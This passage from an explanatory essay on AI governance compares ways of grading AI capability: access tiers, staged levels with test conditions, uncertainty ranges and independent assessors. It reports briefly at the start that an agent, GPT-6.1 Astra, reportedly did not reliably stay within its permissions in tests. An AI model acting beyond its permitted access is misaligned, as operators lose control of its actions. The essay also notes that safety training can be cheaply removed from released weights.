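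They also have no data yet on whether different reviewers would choose the same levels, and both examples come from their own company. The method assumes that an agent will stay within its permissions, which GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did not do reliably in OpenAI's tests.

### Tiers of access

An operator's permissions do not bind someone who obtains the model and runs it elsewhere. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from the advocacy group SAFE AI Foundation, therefore grades who may use a system and on what terms. Its first tier, for learning, allows anonymous use and open weights. The second, for research and development, adds registration and monitoring as capability rises. The third, for the most capable systems, is open only to vetted organisations, with a record of every use.

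Assessors would rate a system on capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings would set the tier. A tutoring program rated 1 for intended use, 1 for consequences, 2 for capability and 3 for autonomy would be in tier 3, although its average is 1.75. In a level gate, by contrast, the weakest result determines the level. Using the highest rating suits a search for danger because low ratings elsewhere cannot offset a high one. It also avoids arithmetic on ordinal levels.

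The rule will put some harmless systems in too high a tier. If each rating has an independent 5 percent chance of being too high, a system that belongs in tier 1 on all four ratings has about a 19 percent chance of ending up higher. As a further precaution, MAIAM lets assessors place a system one tier up until its developer supplies the missing safety evidence. This gives developers a reason to supply the evidence, but small organisations may struggle to pay for the tests.

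The case for the top tier depends on what can happen to a model after its release. MAIAM cites work by Lermen and others, who removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 using less than $200 of computing. A rating of the original model would not apply to the altered one, and the original developer could not recall the copies. MAIAM acknowledges that weights will leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restrictions leave fewer people in control of powerful AI.

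Nobody has tested the scheme, and its top boundary is unclear. MAIAM describes tier 3 systems as "at or near the frontier". If that means close to the best models of the day, a dangerous model could drop to tier 2 because a better one appeared. A regulator would need to tie tier 3 to a fixed dangerous ability instead.

### Keeping the stages and adding conditions

An easier repair is to keep a staged scale and require certain information with every level. To see what each piece of information adds, suppose a law places a model at level 3 for cyber ability if it can complete at least 80 percent of the tasks in a particular test, and requires extra safeguards at that level.

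The law should name the test, its version, the software around the model and the number of attempts allowed. Naming a test lets others check a claim, but it also gives developers a target. The assessor should therefore keep the questions private, replace them regularly and confirm that they measure cyber ability rather than something else, such as the ability to follow long instructions. The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues could help confirm what the questions measure.

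The result also needs an uncertainty range. If a model completes 164 of 200 tasks, its score is 82 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from about 76 to 87 percent. Its true success rate could well be above 80 percent but could also be below it, so the right level depends on the purpose. For safeguards, the regulator should treat the model as level 3, while a security firm that wanted to rely on level 3 performance should wait for more evidence. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the range but would not reveal an ability that poor elicitation had hidden.

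Every rating should expire, perhaps after six months or sooner if the software around the model changes substantially. The safeguards should stay in force after the rating expires, until a new test shows the model no longer needs them. Otherwise a developer could escape them by delaying the test.

An outside assessor should decide which level a system has reached. MAIAM compares three ways of doing this. Developers can rate their own systems, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Thresholds set by legislators have more authority, but they are coarse and take longer to set. MAIAM favors the third option, an independent body that certifies systems against published criteria, and notes that governments can combine all three. The assessor will be freer to report bad news if the developer neither chooses nor directly pays it.

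Finally, the law needs a rule for revision. Replacing an easy test with a harder one can unintentionally change the scale. Lewis notes that when researchers join tests for different school years into one scale, children's progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on the method. To detect this, the assessor should run the old and new tests on the same models and publish both results.

A stage that meets all these conditions would be much easier to verify than one based on "most aspects". But a system reaching that stage still wouldn't be evidence of harm unless someone linked the stage to an estimate of expected harm.

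### Comparing the methods

The best choice depends on who has to use the result and how much they can spend on testing. These ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has compared the methods in practice:

| Method | Ease of communication | Cost | Resistance to gaming | Usefulness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand profiles | Low; 18 numbers need explaining | Moderate; software does most of the grading | Moderate; published questions can leak | Good for approving a specific job |
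| Time horizons | High, though people often misread the hours | High; skilled people must do the tasks | Moderate; cheating can distort results | Good for a fixed mark on a fixed set of tasks |
| Calculated sequences | Low | Low; a small model can check the problems | High against leaks, lower against practice | Poor; no established link to harm |
| Capability and permission levels | High | Moderate; each system needs a review | Low without audits | Good when an operator wants to grant more autonomy |
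| Access tiers | High | High; providers must vet and monitor users | Moderate; users may lie and weights may leak | Potentially good, but untested |
| Stages with conditions | High | Moderate to high; ratings need renewing | Moderate; better with private tests | Good if the tested ability is itself dangerous |

Simple stages do well on the first criterion, which matters more than researchers sometimes acknowledge. Zheng and colleagues designed their levels for lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and argue that staff will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. The ADeLe Team considers its method more robust than the OECD's expert ratings, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement ADeLe, especially for policymakers.

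The unit objection also gives some support to stages. If the evidence gives only an order, a few broad levels may describe it more accurately than an index with one decimal place. Lewis points out that people already use exam results this way. Teachers award marks out of 100, but universities and employers mostly use them to rank candidates or decide who has passed. Regulators' decisions are often just as coarse, such as whether a company may release a model.

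A simple level doesn't have to replace the evidence behind it. A minister could work with "cyber level 3, valid until June" while the assessor's staff kept the test scores, the uncertainty range and the profile on file. If the company appealed, those records would show whether the model had clearly passed the level 3 threshold or had scored within a few tasks of it.
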